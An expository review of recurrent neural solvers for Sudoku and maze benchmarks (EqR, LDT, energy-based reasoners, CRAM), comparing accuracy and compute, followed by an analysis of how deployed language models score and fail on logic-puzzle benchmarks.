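The Equilibrium Reasoner (EqR) of Huang and colleagues is a TRM with a modified training procedure. They describe a recurrent network as ending up in attractors, which are states, or small groups of states, that nearby states move toward. A puzzle can have a correct attractor, which decodes to the solution, and false ones, like the false fixed points that Ren and Liu found in HRM. The training is meant to make the correct attractor easy to reach.

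TRM always starts from the same hidden state. EqR starts from random numbers, so during training the network has to find the solution from many different places. Each update also includes some damping and noise:

*z* ← *z* + 0.95(*f*(*z*, *x*) − *z*) + 0.01*ε*

Here *x* is the puzzle, *f*(*z*, *x*) is the new state the network proposes, and *ε* is fresh random noise. The state moves 95% of the way to the proposed one and then gets a small random push, which can free it from a weak false attractor.

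After training, the solver can run for longer or restart from new random states:

| Network and test-time compute | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| TRM-style baseline, 16 segments | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| EqR, 16 segments | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| EqR, 64 segments | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| EqR, 64 segments, best of 128 runs | 99.8% | 93.0% |

On Sudoku, the new training alone added less than two points, and extra computation added the other 13. The last row uses 512 times as many segments per puzzle as the second. The new training seems to help much more on mazes, but Helbling and colleagues dispute the 44.9% baseline, and TRM did far better on Maze-Unique in other tests.

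EqR chooses one of its 128 boards without seeing the solution, by keeping the run whose hidden state changed least over its last few passes. With an ordinary TRM, this rule can do worse than a majority vote, because TRM's state also settles on wrong boards. With EqR, it matches or beats the vote, although Huang and colleagues stress that a settled state does not prove the answer is correct. The rule matters less on Sudoku, where a program can check each board, than on problems whose answers are hard to check.

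Huang and colleagues also built up their baseline one ingredient at a time, which shows that reusing layers in a loop was necessary but that much of the benefit depended on the training schedule. A network with 42 separate blocks of layers solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of the test puzzles, so it had mostly memorised. Using two blocks 21 times each raised the test score to 32.6% with about a twentieth of the parameters. Running this loop 16 times as long, with a weight update after every segment, raised it to 74.7%, compared with 47.1% when the same segments were supervised but the weights were updated only once at the end. Adding HRM's two-speed hierarchy gained another 1.8 points, and learned halting during training brought the total to 84.8%.

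### Candidate lists instead of a carried state

The Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT) of Davis and colleagues discards its hidden state after every step and passes on only a list of candidates for each cell, which takes 729 yes-or-no entries for a 9×9 Sudoku. These lists form a lattice, an ordered set of states that runs from "every digit is possible in every blank cell" down to a contradiction, where some cell has no candidates left. Each step can remove candidates but not add them.

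Each step works as follows:

1. The network reads the candidate lists and passes them through the same four layers 16 times.
2. It outputs a confidence for each candidate that some solution still allows it, and one further confidence that the board contains a contradiction.
3. The solver removes every candidate with a confidence below about 0.1.
4. If the confidence in a contradiction is above 0.6, or a cell has no candidates left, the solver abandons the attempt and starts again from the original puzzle.
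5. If every cell has exactly one candidate, the solver returns the grid.
6. Otherwise, it picks an undecided cell at random, fixes it to the digit that the network scores highest, and takes another step.

The top row of the order-2 Sudoku from earlier, which begins with a 1 and has the solution 1 2 3 4, can illustrate a step. The confidences here are invented:

| Cell in row 1 | Confidence in 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Candidates left |
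|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.01, 0.55, 0.02, 0.60 | 2 and 4 |
| Third | 0.02, 0.05, 0.97, 0.04 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0.02, 0.01, 0.30, 0.85 | 3 and 4 |

If the confidence in a contradiction is 0.2, the solver carries on and has to guess, since the row is unfinished. If it picks the second cell and the network rates 4 highest, the next step starts with 1, 4 and 3 in place and only 3 or 4 allowed in the last cell, but both digits are already in the row. A well-trained network gives both a low confidence, so the solver removes them and ends the attempt because the cell has no digits left.

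The next attempt can go differently because the solver picks cells at random. It also randomly relabels the digits and rotates or mirrors the board before each call to the network, and reverses these changes afterwards. The solver runs 64 attempts in parallel and abstains if none produces a grid within 1,000 rounds.

The network trains on positions that its own search reaches. A candidate counts as correct if the known solution uses it and still fits the current lists. Training penalises removing a correct candidate eight times as heavily as keeping a wrong one, because a removed candidate cannot return in the same attempt. A quarter of the training puzzles start with some wrong digits filled in, which gives the network more contradictions to learn from.

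Because restarting after a contradiction seems more wasteful than backtracking, Davis and colleagues tested alternatives on a version of LDT trained for half as long. Returning to the position before the last guess lowered accuracy by 19.6 percentage points, partly because the solver could make the same guess again. Also ruling out the failed digit reduced the loss to 0.6 points. The best alternative returned to a random earlier guess and ruled out the digit tried there. It matched the accuracy of restarts with slightly fewer network calls.

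Backtracking relies on the deductions made before the guess being correct. In this solver, 1.8% of removals eliminated the correct digit, although this figure includes removals made after a wrong guess. A short backtrack leaves an earlier wrong removal in place, while a restart undoes it.

### How search and loops contribute

Davis and colleagues trained LDT on 1,000 puzzles and their symmetric variants in 13 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The 800,000-parameter model solved 99.988% of the 422,786 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles within 1,000 rounds and 99.999% within 10,000. Across three trained networks and 1.27 million puzzle evaluations, it returned four wrong grids and gave no answer on the other puzzles it failed to solve.

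Much of this accuracy comes from search, since about 75% of the puzzles were still unsolved after one round. Better deduction shortens the search. Training the network for 4,000 steps instead of 1,000 cut the median number of network passes per solved puzzle from 1,142 to 162.

The loop inside each step matters just as much. In the half-trained version, Davis and colleagues varied how often the network applied its four layers:

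| Internal iterations | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% |
| 2 | 93.4% |
| 4 | 99.7% |
| 16 | 99.9% |

The single-iteration network also used a sixteenth of the 16-iteration network's training compute. With equal compute it reached 89.1%, and with four times as much, 96.6%. Training on the full set of 3.8 million puzzles brought it to 97.6%. The network with 16 separate layers solved 99.7%, but it had four times as many parameters as the looped network and returned 17 wrong grids in 12,288 puzzles. The looped network returned none in 30,720. Deduction on these puzzles needs deep computation, which a loop can provide with few parameters.

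A version with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.0% of Maze-Hard when trained on one stored path per maze, and 99.8% when trained on 512 sampled shortest paths. In the second case, a cell counted as correct if it was on any path that still fitted the current state. Both scores accept any shortest path and are biased upward, like the lenient HRM and TRM scores from Davis and colleagues.

LDT is not reliable on every new puzzle. After training on snowflake Sudokus with four to six hexagons, it solved half of those with ten hexagons and returned wrong answers for 31%. After training on six to eight hexagons, it completed 99.4% of puzzles with nine or ten. On ARC-AGI, where each task has its own rule, a simple version of LDT reached only about 36%, and search did not help because the network could no longer detect contradictions reliably.

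### Does carrying a hidden state help?

HRM and TRM carry their hidden states from one segment to the next. Davis and colleagues tested whether LDT would benefit from something similar. In one version, the network's final hidden state became an extra input to the next step. In another, the network carried forward a separate scratchpad of vectors. They also trained a control with the same scratchpad reset to zero at every step.

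| What the solver passes on | Puzzles solved | Change on the same puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate lists only | 98.4% | – |
| Lists and final hidden state | 71.6% | −24.7 points |
| Lists and scratchpad | 43.3% | −55.2 points |
| Lists only, scratchpad reset each step | 85.8% | −10.4 points |

The first score is lower than LDT's usual score because the researchers had to switch off the random relabelling of digits between steps. Relabelling the digits would make the vector carried between steps lose its meaning.

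The control shows that part of the drop in score came from the scratchpad design itself. Carrying over the scratchpad's contents lowered the score by another 42.6 points compared with resetting it. The two solvers that carried a continuous state failed because they ran out of rounds. They almost never returned a wrong grid, and they removed correct candidates less often than the standard version.

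Davis and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two designs. The scratchpad versions had eight supervised outputs per network call instead of 16. Training did not trace errors back across steps, so the network received no direct signal about what to store for later. The missing signal is probably not the whole explanation, since TRM also trains without tracing errors from one segment to the next and still makes good use of its carried state. Davis and colleagues also did not test a state the network can revise freely, like TRM's, alongside lists that only shrink.

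LDT still relied on continuous hidden states in this experiment. It updates hidden vectors 16 times within every step, and cutting this to one pass lowered its solve rate by half. But it did not need a hidden state that lasts for the whole search, because the candidate lists worked better for that purpose. This weakens the claim that recurrent solvers do well on Sudoku because they keep their reasoning in a continuous space. Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers, which write tokens, also pass on candidate lists in their summaries, and they solve nearly as large a share of the same benchmark.

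### Using one score for everything

Choosing an update, deciding when to stop and picking the best of several runs are separate problems in most recurrent solvers. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, handle all three with one learned number, the energy, which should be low when the hidden state decodes to a good answer. Leaving out noise and rescaling, each update is

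*z* ← *z* − *α*∇*E*(*z*; *x*)

The solver moves the state *z* a small step against the gradient ∇*E*, which points in the direction where the energy rises fastest. It stops on Sudoku when the gradient is almost zero, and it keeps the lowest-energy result from several finished runs.

This Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR), with 1.8 million parameters, solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme in a single run and 99.9% when it chose among five runs, so repeated attempts are not the only way to improve on TRM's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues replaced the energy with a directly learned update in a slightly simpler version of the model, single-run accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. TRM also learns its updates directly but did much better than this altered network, so the result shows that the energy is important within this training recipe, but not that other recurrent networks need one. Training through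 gradient steps also requires second derivatives, so each update takes more computation.

*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of parameters by building the puzzle's structure into the network. Cells exchange messages only if a rule connects them, as in the 2017 network of Palm and colleagues. The training methods come from HRM and TRM. At about 32,000 parameters, a network like Palm's, trained by backpropagation through the whole loop, solved 13.2% of Sudoku-Extreme. The new network solved 98.2% in a single noisy run and 99.9% when it selected an answer from 64 runs.

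Salvatori and colleagues then combined this wiring with LDT's candidate lists. The combined solver reached about 99% with 16,000 parameters after roughly ten minutes of training on a GPU. The wiring helped even more on mazes. An LDT with 32,000 parameters solved 18.6% of Maze-Unique, while a version that also used the puzzle's graph solved 99.4%.

### CRAM and the cost of a pair

Hoover and colleagues went further and removed the deep network altogether. Their Compact Reasoning Associative Memory (CRAM) is a trainable form of an energy that John Hopfield and David Tank used in the 1980s to solve constraint problems with weights they set by hand. For Sudoku, it assigns each cell *i* a list *p*ᵢ of nine probabilities, one for each digit. The energy of a board is

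*E*(*p*) = (1/*β*) Σ *p*ᵢ · log *p*ᵢ + ½ Σ *p*ᵢᵀ*K*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ + Σ *B*ᵢ · *p*ᵢ

The middle sum counts each pair of different cells twice, once in each order, so it has a factor of ½. *K*ᵢⱼ is a table with a cost for every combination of a digit in cell *i* and a digit in cell *j*. *B*ᵢ holds a cost for each digit in cell *i*, and *β* controls how strongly the first term favours uncertainty. When each cell has one definite digit, the first term is zero and the energy is the sum of the pair and single-cell costs of those digits.

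The rules of Sudoku fit this form exactly. Each pair of cells that share a row, column or block adds 1 to the energy if both hold the same digit, and 0 otherwise. The energy is then the number of conflicting pairs, and with the clues fixed, only a solution has an energy of zero. The order-2 board with two swapped digits, used earlier to illustrate a trap, has an energy of 2. Correcting one of the swapped cells leaves the energy at 2, so a search that accepted only improvements would get stuck here too.

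CRAM therefore searches partly at random. It fills the blanks with random digits, then repeatedly picks a cell with an unusually high penalty and draws a new digit for it, favouring digits with lower penalties. It runs four such searches on each Sudoku. The solver stops when any board's energy is below that of the training solutions or within a small tolerance of it, and abstains if no search reaches that level within its budget.

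Training takes a solved grid and, without running this search, compares the correct digit for each blank cell of the original puzzle with the alternatives, while all the other cells keep their correct values. It then adjusts the costs so that the correct digit has a lower cost than the others. A penalty on non-zero costs removes those that the examples don't support. On 1,000 puzzles, training takes 32 weight updates and 42 milliseconds on one GPU, not counting a one-time start-up of less than a second.

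CRAM solved 99.996% of its test puzzles. In 1,238,358 searches across three trained models, it returned no wrong grids and ran out of budget 51 times. Hoover and colleagues did not specify which cells share a row, column or block, but in every training run CRAM learned positive costs for equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that do. With hand-set costs that used a single non-zero value, the same search solved every test puzzle.

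Much of CRAM's speed comes from how it is trained. When Hoover and colleagues instead trained the same energy function by backpropagating errors through ten update steps, it solved only 48.8% of the test puzzles after about five hours.

### The solvers side by side

Hoover and colleagues reran most of these solvers on the same type of GPU and counted the arithmetic operations that each used per puzzle. The results for Sudoku-Extreme include the flow-based model of Helbling and colleagues:

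| Solver | Puzzles solved | Parameters | Operations per puzzle | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 54.6% | 27 million | 220 billion | 1.2 hours |
| TRM | 85.7% | 5 million | 411 billion | 2.5 hours |
| Flow Reasoning Model | 99.1% | 7 million | 3.9 trillion | 2.9 hours |
| EqR | 99.5% | 5 million | 211 trillion | 2.0 hours |
| EBR | 99.85% | 1.8 million | 337 billion | 2.8 hours |
| Tiny Recursive Message Passing | 99.87% | 32,800 | 4.6 trillion | 9.0 hours |
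| CRAM | 99.996% | 7,700 | 2 billion | 0.04 seconds |
| CRAM with hand-set costs | 100% | 1 | 0.1 billion | none |

CRAM's parameter counts include only the values that are non-zero after training. It starts with 263,169 parameters, and the hand-set version reuses one value many times. Hoover and colleagues wrote their own version of Tiny Recursive Message Passing because its training code was not public. They scored EqR on 10,000 puzzles to save computation.

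LDT is missing from this comparison. Davis and colleagues estimate that it uses about 1.5 trillion operations per puzzle, and their estimates for HRM, TRM and EqR closely match those in the table. LDT therefore uses fewer operations than EqR but many more than EBR or CRAM.

Across these solvers, more computation does not reliably mean higher accuracy. EqR uses about 600 times as many operations as EBR but solves slightly fewer puzzles. Within a single design, extra runs or longer searches usually improve accuracy, but how much computation they require depends on the design.

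The solvers also differ in how reliable their stopping rules are. When EqR's learned halting rule stopped on Sudoku-Extreme, the board was wrong 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for EBR's gradient rule. EBR's rule does not work on Maze-Unique because the gradient stays large even at a correct route. EqR's training on these mazes was unstable. Three runs with the settings in its public code solved 100%, 99.6% and 0% of the mazes.

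### A warning about the benchmarks

Hoover and colleagues conclude from CRAM that researchers should be wary of using these puzzles to judge whether recurrent reasoning will scale to harder problems. A high score shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells. Short programs like Norvig's could already solve hard Sudokus quickly. The new finding is that a very simple model can learn the rules from examples almost instantly. A deep recurrent network that reaches 99.9% may have learned something more general, but its score is not evidence of this.

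However, CRAM had considerable help from its design and training. Its energy has a term for every pair of cells, which matches the form of Sudoku's rules, and its training relabels the digits at random. It had more help on Maze-Unique, where Hoover and colleagues let only cells within a 3×3 neighbourhood affect each other and used the same terms across the whole maze. This left 18 parameters, and CRAM solved every test maze after 0.13 seconds of training.

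CRAM's maze search starts from a hand-chosen board in which every open cell is marked as part of the route. Each move unmarks a dead end until only the route remains, a method called dead-end filling. The starting board is essential because an empty board has a lower energy than the correct route on every development maze, so an exact search for the lowest energy would give the wrong answer. CRAM's perfect score on these mazes therefore depends on the search procedure as well as on what the model learned.

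Pairwise costs are not enough for Maze-Hard, and CRAM solved none of its test mazes. The mazes contain loops, and choosing the shorter way around a loop requires the distances to the goal, which CRAM has nowhere to store. Hoover and colleagues then gave each open cell an additional hidden number. The goal receives a constant input, and every cell repeatedly adds up its neighbours' numbers and divides the sum by a learned value greater than 4. The numbers converge to values that decrease with distance from the goal, and the search uses them to decide which cells to keep.

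With this hidden layer, CRAM solved 99.9% of Maze-Hard using 29 parameters and less than 30 seconds of training, even when only an exact match to the stored path counted as correct. It could match that path because the labels record the route that breadth-first search finds when it tries down, left, right and up in that order, and five of the 29 parameters let the model learn a preference among directions. The fixed search order also helps explain how TRM reproduced the stored path so often.

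The hidden numbers are a small form of latent recurrent computation, and without them CRAM could not solve the mazes with loops. A continuous hidden state is therefore useful when a puzzle depends on quantities that do not appear in the answer. Here the researchers knew which quantity the task required and designed the layer to compute it. HRM and TRM had to find a usable internal representation from the examples alone. Hoover and colleagues say that learning such quantities without knowing the task in advance is an open problem for energies like theirs.

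## Tests of deployed language models

Researchers trained the recurrent solvers on puzzles from the same benchmarks they later used to test them. When they test a deployed language model, meaning one a company already offers to users, they don't first train it on these puzzles. The model receives the rules and a puzzle in a prompt, writes a chain of thought and gives an answer. Its score depends partly on the testers' choices, such as how much text they let it write, whether they give it a way to check its work, and how they count failed requests.

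### From 0% to 68% on Sudoku-Extreme

In 2025, Wang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 scored 0% on both Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard. In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave 200 puzzles from each benchmark to Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4, and no model solved any. A result of 0 out of 200 makes a true success rate above about 2% unlikely.

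In October 2026, Davis and colleagues tested three newer models on the first 50 puzzles of each test set. They also included their snowflake Sudokus, using only puzzles that require their simple rating program to guess:

| Benchmark | Model | Solved | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 |
| Sudoku-Extreme | GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 |
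| Sudoku-Extreme | GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 |
| Maze-Hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 14,319 | $0.29 |
| Maze-Hard | GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 11,906 | $0.60 |
| Maze-Hard | GPT-6.1 Sol | 12% | 11,457 | $0.12 |
| Snowflake Sudoku | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 3,797 | $0.08 |
| Snowflake Sudoku | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 2,303 | $0.13 |
| Snowflake Sudoku | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 2,447 | $0.03 |

These percentages are rough because they come from only 50 puzzles. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 79% for GPT-6 Astra's 68%, and from about 40% to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5's 54%. The totals therefore don't establish which model is better at Sudoku, though they do rule out a true rate near zero for either.

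At the same average cost, running GPT-6 Astra on all 422,786 test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme would cost about $600,000. GPT-6.1 Sol solved fewer puzzles but cost about $0.43 for each puzzle it solved, compared with $1.89 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.09 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

Davis and colleagues ran the October tests at "high" reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. They allowed at most 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle. If a model reached either limit, or the request ended in an error on the provider's side, they counted the puzzle as unsolved. On Sudoku-Extreme, the 50 attempts by each model ended as follows:

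| Outcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 27 | 34 | 22 |
| Reached the token limit | 14 | – | – |
| Provider error | – | 6 | 11 |
| Grid with a repeated digit in a row, column or block | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Other failures | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The last row is 50 minus the total of the other outcomes. It includes grids in which the model changed one of the clues.

Without the attempts in the second and third rows, the success rates would be 75% for Claude Opus 5.5, 77% for GPT-6 Astra and 56% for GPT-6.1 Sol. These figures probably overestimate what the models would score without limits, because the unfinished puzzles are likely to be harder than average. Some provider errors came only after long runs of up to 52 minutes.

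Claude Opus 5.5 wrote more than half of its tokens on the 14 puzzles where it reached the token limit. On the other 36, it averaged about 32,000 tokens per puzzle. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the 14, or it might have kept repeating the same reasoning.

GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the least text and returned by far the most grids with a repeated digit. Reading along the rows and columns reveals such errors, so the model either did not check its final grid or checked it badly.

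The models failed on mazes in other ways. On average, they wrote far less text than the limit allowed, and they usually returned an answer. Each model returned between 14 and 21 paths that reached the goal but were too long. Davis and colleagues accepted any shortest path, so these were real mistakes. This was also the most common kind of mistake their own trained solver made.

Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed grids, nearly always with a row one character short. The task is partly a test of copying, since the model has to reprint all 900 cells to mark a route through about 110 of them. But the format cannot explain most of the gap between these models and the recurrent solvers, because no model would have scored above 62% even if every malformed grid had contained a shortest path.

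### Better models or different settings

The rise from 0% in April to 68% in October may not reflect six months of progress, because the test settings may have differed. Davis and colleagues used the same prompts both times, which asked for only the completed grid. They list the reasoning effort, token limit and time limit for October but not for April, although they describe the April models as chain-of-thought models.

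Those settings can determine whether a model solves almost no puzzles or a substantial share of them. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that scored zero in April, solved 0.3% of the puzzles without extended thinking, Anthropic's name for a long chain of thought before the answer, and 27.3% with it. Raising the model's effort setting to the maximum without extended thinking made no difference. If the April tests ran without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6's zero would be weak evidence of how well it solves Sudokus by writing out its reasoning.

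The snowflake puzzles give another reason for doubt. The April models also scored 0 out of 200 on an earlier set of these, which Davis and colleagues had not limited to puzzles that require guessing. Some had extra clues added back. In October, two models solved all 50 of the harder puzzles in a few thousand tokens each. It would be surprising if three leading models from the same year, allowed that many tokens, could not solve even one of the easier puzzles.

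A more obvious limitation of the 2025 result is the context length, which Wang and colleagues list as 8K (roughly 8,000 tokens) for Claude 3.7. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged four times that many tokens on puzzles where it did not reach its own limit. A model restricted to 8,000 tokens would probably have failed most of the puzzles that Claude Opus 5.5 solved, even with an equally good method.

Newer models are probably also better at these puzzles. According to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort solved only 20% of the 15 Sudokus in Waugh's benchmark, or three puzzles, when it had to answer in one go. GPT-5.2 came before GPT-5.4, which was used in the April tests. But Waugh's puzzles and answer format differ too much from Sudoku-Extreme's for a direct comparison. Rerunning the April models under the October settings would show how much of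 the rise came from the models.

### The effect of reasoning effort

Waugh tested GPT-5.2 at five levels of reasoning effort. In one version of the test, the model had to return all its moves in a single answer. In the other, it could make moves one at a time, ask a program to check the board, and start again if necessary:

| Reasoning effort | Single answer | With repeated checking |
|---|---|---|
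| None | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Extra high | 27.0% | 56.0% |

The single-answer scores are from all 300 puzzles. The checking scores are from 30 puzzles at the first four levels and 84 at the highest, so the last two scores in that column are not exactly comparable.

GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at the highest effort setting as it did with no reasoning. The puzzles and the model's name stayed the same and only the effort setting changed, so this is strong evidence that a deployed model can solve more puzzles by writing out more steps. The comparison does not show which part of the extra text was useful.

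More effort also made the model less reliable. At the highest level, 35% of single-answer requests failed after one to four hours without returning an answer. The failures clustered between two and three hours, so Waugh suspected a time limit on the provider's servers. About 42% of the returned answers were correct. As in the October tests, unfinished runs therefore made up a large part of the failure rate.

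The number of moves in a puzzle's solution explained only about 9% of the variation in models' solve rates. The amount by which a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained about 39%. Waugh suggests that a solution with a repeating pattern lets a model build on partial progress, while an irregular one requires a new decision at each step.

### Checking the board and trying again

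The checking program in Waugh's test identifies which rule a board breaks and in which cells. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 0.3% of 300 puzzles in a single answer and 30.0% of a smaller set of 30 with the program's feedback. It had solved none of those 30 in a single answer.

With extended thinking on, Claude's gain was much smaller, from 28.6% to 33.3% on a shared set of 84 puzzles. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the same number of puzzles, so a model that reasons well before answering can still benefit from a checker. Failed requests may also have limited Claude's gain. They ended half of its attempts on the original checking puzzles and 31% of those on the additional ones, while GPT-5.2's failure rates were 28% and 40%.

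With the checker, the model no longer has to keep an accurate copy of the board in its own text or inspect every row, column and block without error. It still has to solve the puzzle, which includes choosing which earlier move to undo.

Checking also gave the models more computation. Across all the models, the median checking session took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest took 1,221 turns and 14.3 hours. Waugh did not test models with the same number of turns but no feedback, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the error reports and how much from the extra time. An attempt with checking cost $9.74 for GPT-5.2 at the highest effort and $10.89 for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, roughly seven times what GPT-6 Astra's single answers cost on Sudoku-Extreme.

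Even so, no model, with or without the checker, solved more than five of the benchmark's 15 Sudokus. Together, the models solved at least one puzzle of each of the 20 kinds, but 49% of the individual puzzles were not solved by any model.

### Scores on Sudoku-Bench

Scores on the Sudoku variants in Sudoku-Bench have also risen, though the published figures are harder to compare. In the original tests by Seely and colleagues in 2025, every model solved less than 15% of the whole benchmark without help. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5 at high effort as the leader on the 9×9 puzzles, with 25.7% solved (18 of 70).

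The improvement is probably larger than the difference between these two numbers, because the first includes the smaller 4×4 and 6×6 grids. Seely and colleagues intended the benchmark's difficulty to rise smoothly from puzzles that the models of 2025 could already solve to puzzles far beyond their ability. The score of 25.7% on the largest grids could therefore come from solving easier variants, without solving any puzzles with a difficult break-in, like *Ascension*. GPT-5 is also several releases older than the models in the October tests.

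### Errors in 750 traces

In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of chain-of-thought failures by labelling errors in traces and then inserting similar errors on purpose. They used six kinds of grid puzzle with rules that apply to the whole grid, such as drawing a single closed loop. None is a Sudoku or a maze, but all require a solver to keep track of a board and undo bad choices. Of the nine models they tested, GPT-5 mini at high effort solved the most hard puzzles, at 24%. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 10%.

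They chose DeepSeek V3.2 for the error study because it was the strongest model whose full chain of thought they could read. They collected 750 traces on five of the puzzles and had GPT-5 mini give each trace up to three labels. Of these traces, 455 ended in failure:

| What the model did in its trace | Share of failed traces |
|---|---|
| Wrote that it could not continue, or asked for a solver | 76% |
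| Repeated nearly the same moves from the same position | 33% |
| Changed how it described the puzzle along the way | 33% |
| Kept to a wrong configuration for three or more steps | 32% |
| Described a board that did not match its own moves | 18% |
| Gave no complete answer | 12% |
| Made a move that broke a rule | 4% |

Giving up, the most common failure label, probably results from earlier trouble. The traces with this label were all at least 22,000 tokens long and averaged 42,000, compared with 35,000 for the other failures, so the model gave up only after a long attempt.

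The mix of errors depended on the puzzle. In Bridges, a player connects all the numbered islands, giving each island as many bridges as its number. The model lost track of the board in 47% of its failed Bridges traces, compared with an average of 18%. Each new bridge changes how many more its two islands can take and can block other bridges, so the model has a lot to keep track of.

These labels are limited evidence because a language model assigned them and because a written chain of thought does not necessarily describe the computation behind an answer, as the experiments with swapped maze traces showed. An error that appears in many failed traces may also not have caused the failures.

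### Inserting errors on purpose

To find out which errors did damage, Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 roughly the first 15% of a correct solution and asked it to continue. In other runs on the same puzzles, they first inserted one kind of error. They used 300 Bridges puzzles and 300 of Undead, in which a player places monsters so that the number visible along each line of sight, including reflections in mirrors, matches a clue:

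| What the researchers inserted | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong line of play that begins at the first move | −20.8 points | −11.3 points |
| One move that breaks a rule | −10.6 points | −11.3 points |
| Altered boards beside a correct list of moves | −7.8 points | −11.7 points |
| Two failed attempts, each followed by a return | no clear effect | no clear effect |

(The introduction to the TopoBench paper puts the drop from a wrong line of play at about 11 points on both puzzles, which does not match the 20.8 points in its detailed results for Bridges.)

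The wrong line of play directly tests backtracking. It broke no obvious rule before the researchers cut it off, so the model started from a position that looked fine but had no solution. To succeed, the model had to discard every move it had been given, and the drop in accuracy shows that it often failed to do so. A wrong guess early in a hard Sudoku creates the same difficulty.

Rule-breaking moves appeared in only 4% of failed traces, but in Undead, inserting one did about as much harm as inserting a wrong line of play. This may be because the record stays consistent with itself. If a model's list of moves and its board both have a 4 in the same cell, comparing them won't reveal an error, and the model would have to check the row, column and block to find a second 4. When the researchers altered only the boards, the model could detect the mismatch with the list of moves. On Bridges, the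 effect of the altered boards was only borderline significant.

Repetition was common in failed traces, but inserting two short detours did no measurable harm. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that repetition is a symptom of searching and not a cause of failure. Their conclusion is convincing about the effect of having a few old attempts in the text. But the detours used little of the 100,000-token limit. The experiment did not test a model that repeats itself for 50,000 tokens and so loses half its room to find the answer. It also did not test whether thousands of cancelled steps make a trace harder to follow, as they seemed to do for the small Sudoku transformers that Brösamle and Eckstein trained on full traces.

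### Reading the grid

Some failures may start before the model makes a move, because tokens do not line up with the cells of a puzzle drawn in text characters. One token may cover parts of two neighbouring cells, and two rows with the same number of cells can have different numbers of tokens. The model therefore has to work out which cell lies below another, which a person can see at a glance. The maze rows with a missing character may have a similar cause, although nobody has tested this on those mazes.

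When Maniparambil and colleagues rewrote the same puzzles as whole numbers separated by commas, so that tokens lined up with cells, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 58.0% to 95.3% on Bridges. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 17 points on Bridges and 28 on Galaxies, a puzzle about dividing a grid into symmetrical regions, but lost 26 on Undead. A model's score in one format can therefore be far above or below its score on the same puzzle in another.

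DeepSeek V3.2 also attempted 50 hard Bridges puzzles with a program that kept track of the board. The program could list how many bridges each island still needed and which islands were connected, but could not suggest moves. With it, accuracy rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of answers that were valid boards rose from half to all. Letting the model request a text drawing of the board did not help. With the simplest set of tools, accuracy was 42% with this option and 46% without it.

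Maniparambil and colleagues take this as evidence that the main bottleneck on Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid rather than reasoning about them. The change of format supports this view quite well. The tool experiment is weaker evidence, because a rise of 10 points is only five puzzles, and the model still failed on half of all the puzzles when it had the constraints in a convenient form.

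The researchers tried 11 variations of the prompt on DeepSeek V3.2, including advice to plan ahead and worked examples of recovering from a mistake. None clearly improved its accuracy on hard Bridges puzzles, and most lowered it. Beresnev and colleagues trained a model on its own failed branches and had more success in getting it to backtrack.

### How models spend longer traces

Traces also become longer on harder puzzles without becoming more successful. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, tested models on 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind at each level. The results for two of the models were:

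| Difficulty | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 accuracy | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
| Easy for people | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Normal for people | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Hard for people | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

Kimi K2, a Chinese model with openly available weights, wrote about three times as much as GPT-5 on the hardest puzzles and solved fewer of them. Between the last two difficulty levels, GPT-5's accuracy fell by a factor of ten while its reasoning traces grew by only 15%. GPT-5 may have stopped searching well before trying enough possibilities.

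Berdoz and colleagues studied how models used their tokens by turning traces from one of the puzzles, Tents, into graphs. In Tents, a player places tents beside trees. Each node in a graph is a claim, such as that a certain cell contains a tent, and arrows run from each claim to those the model derived from it. A program checked each claim it could against the puzzle and its solution. The researchers then separated the claims that led to the solution from those the model made while checking it.

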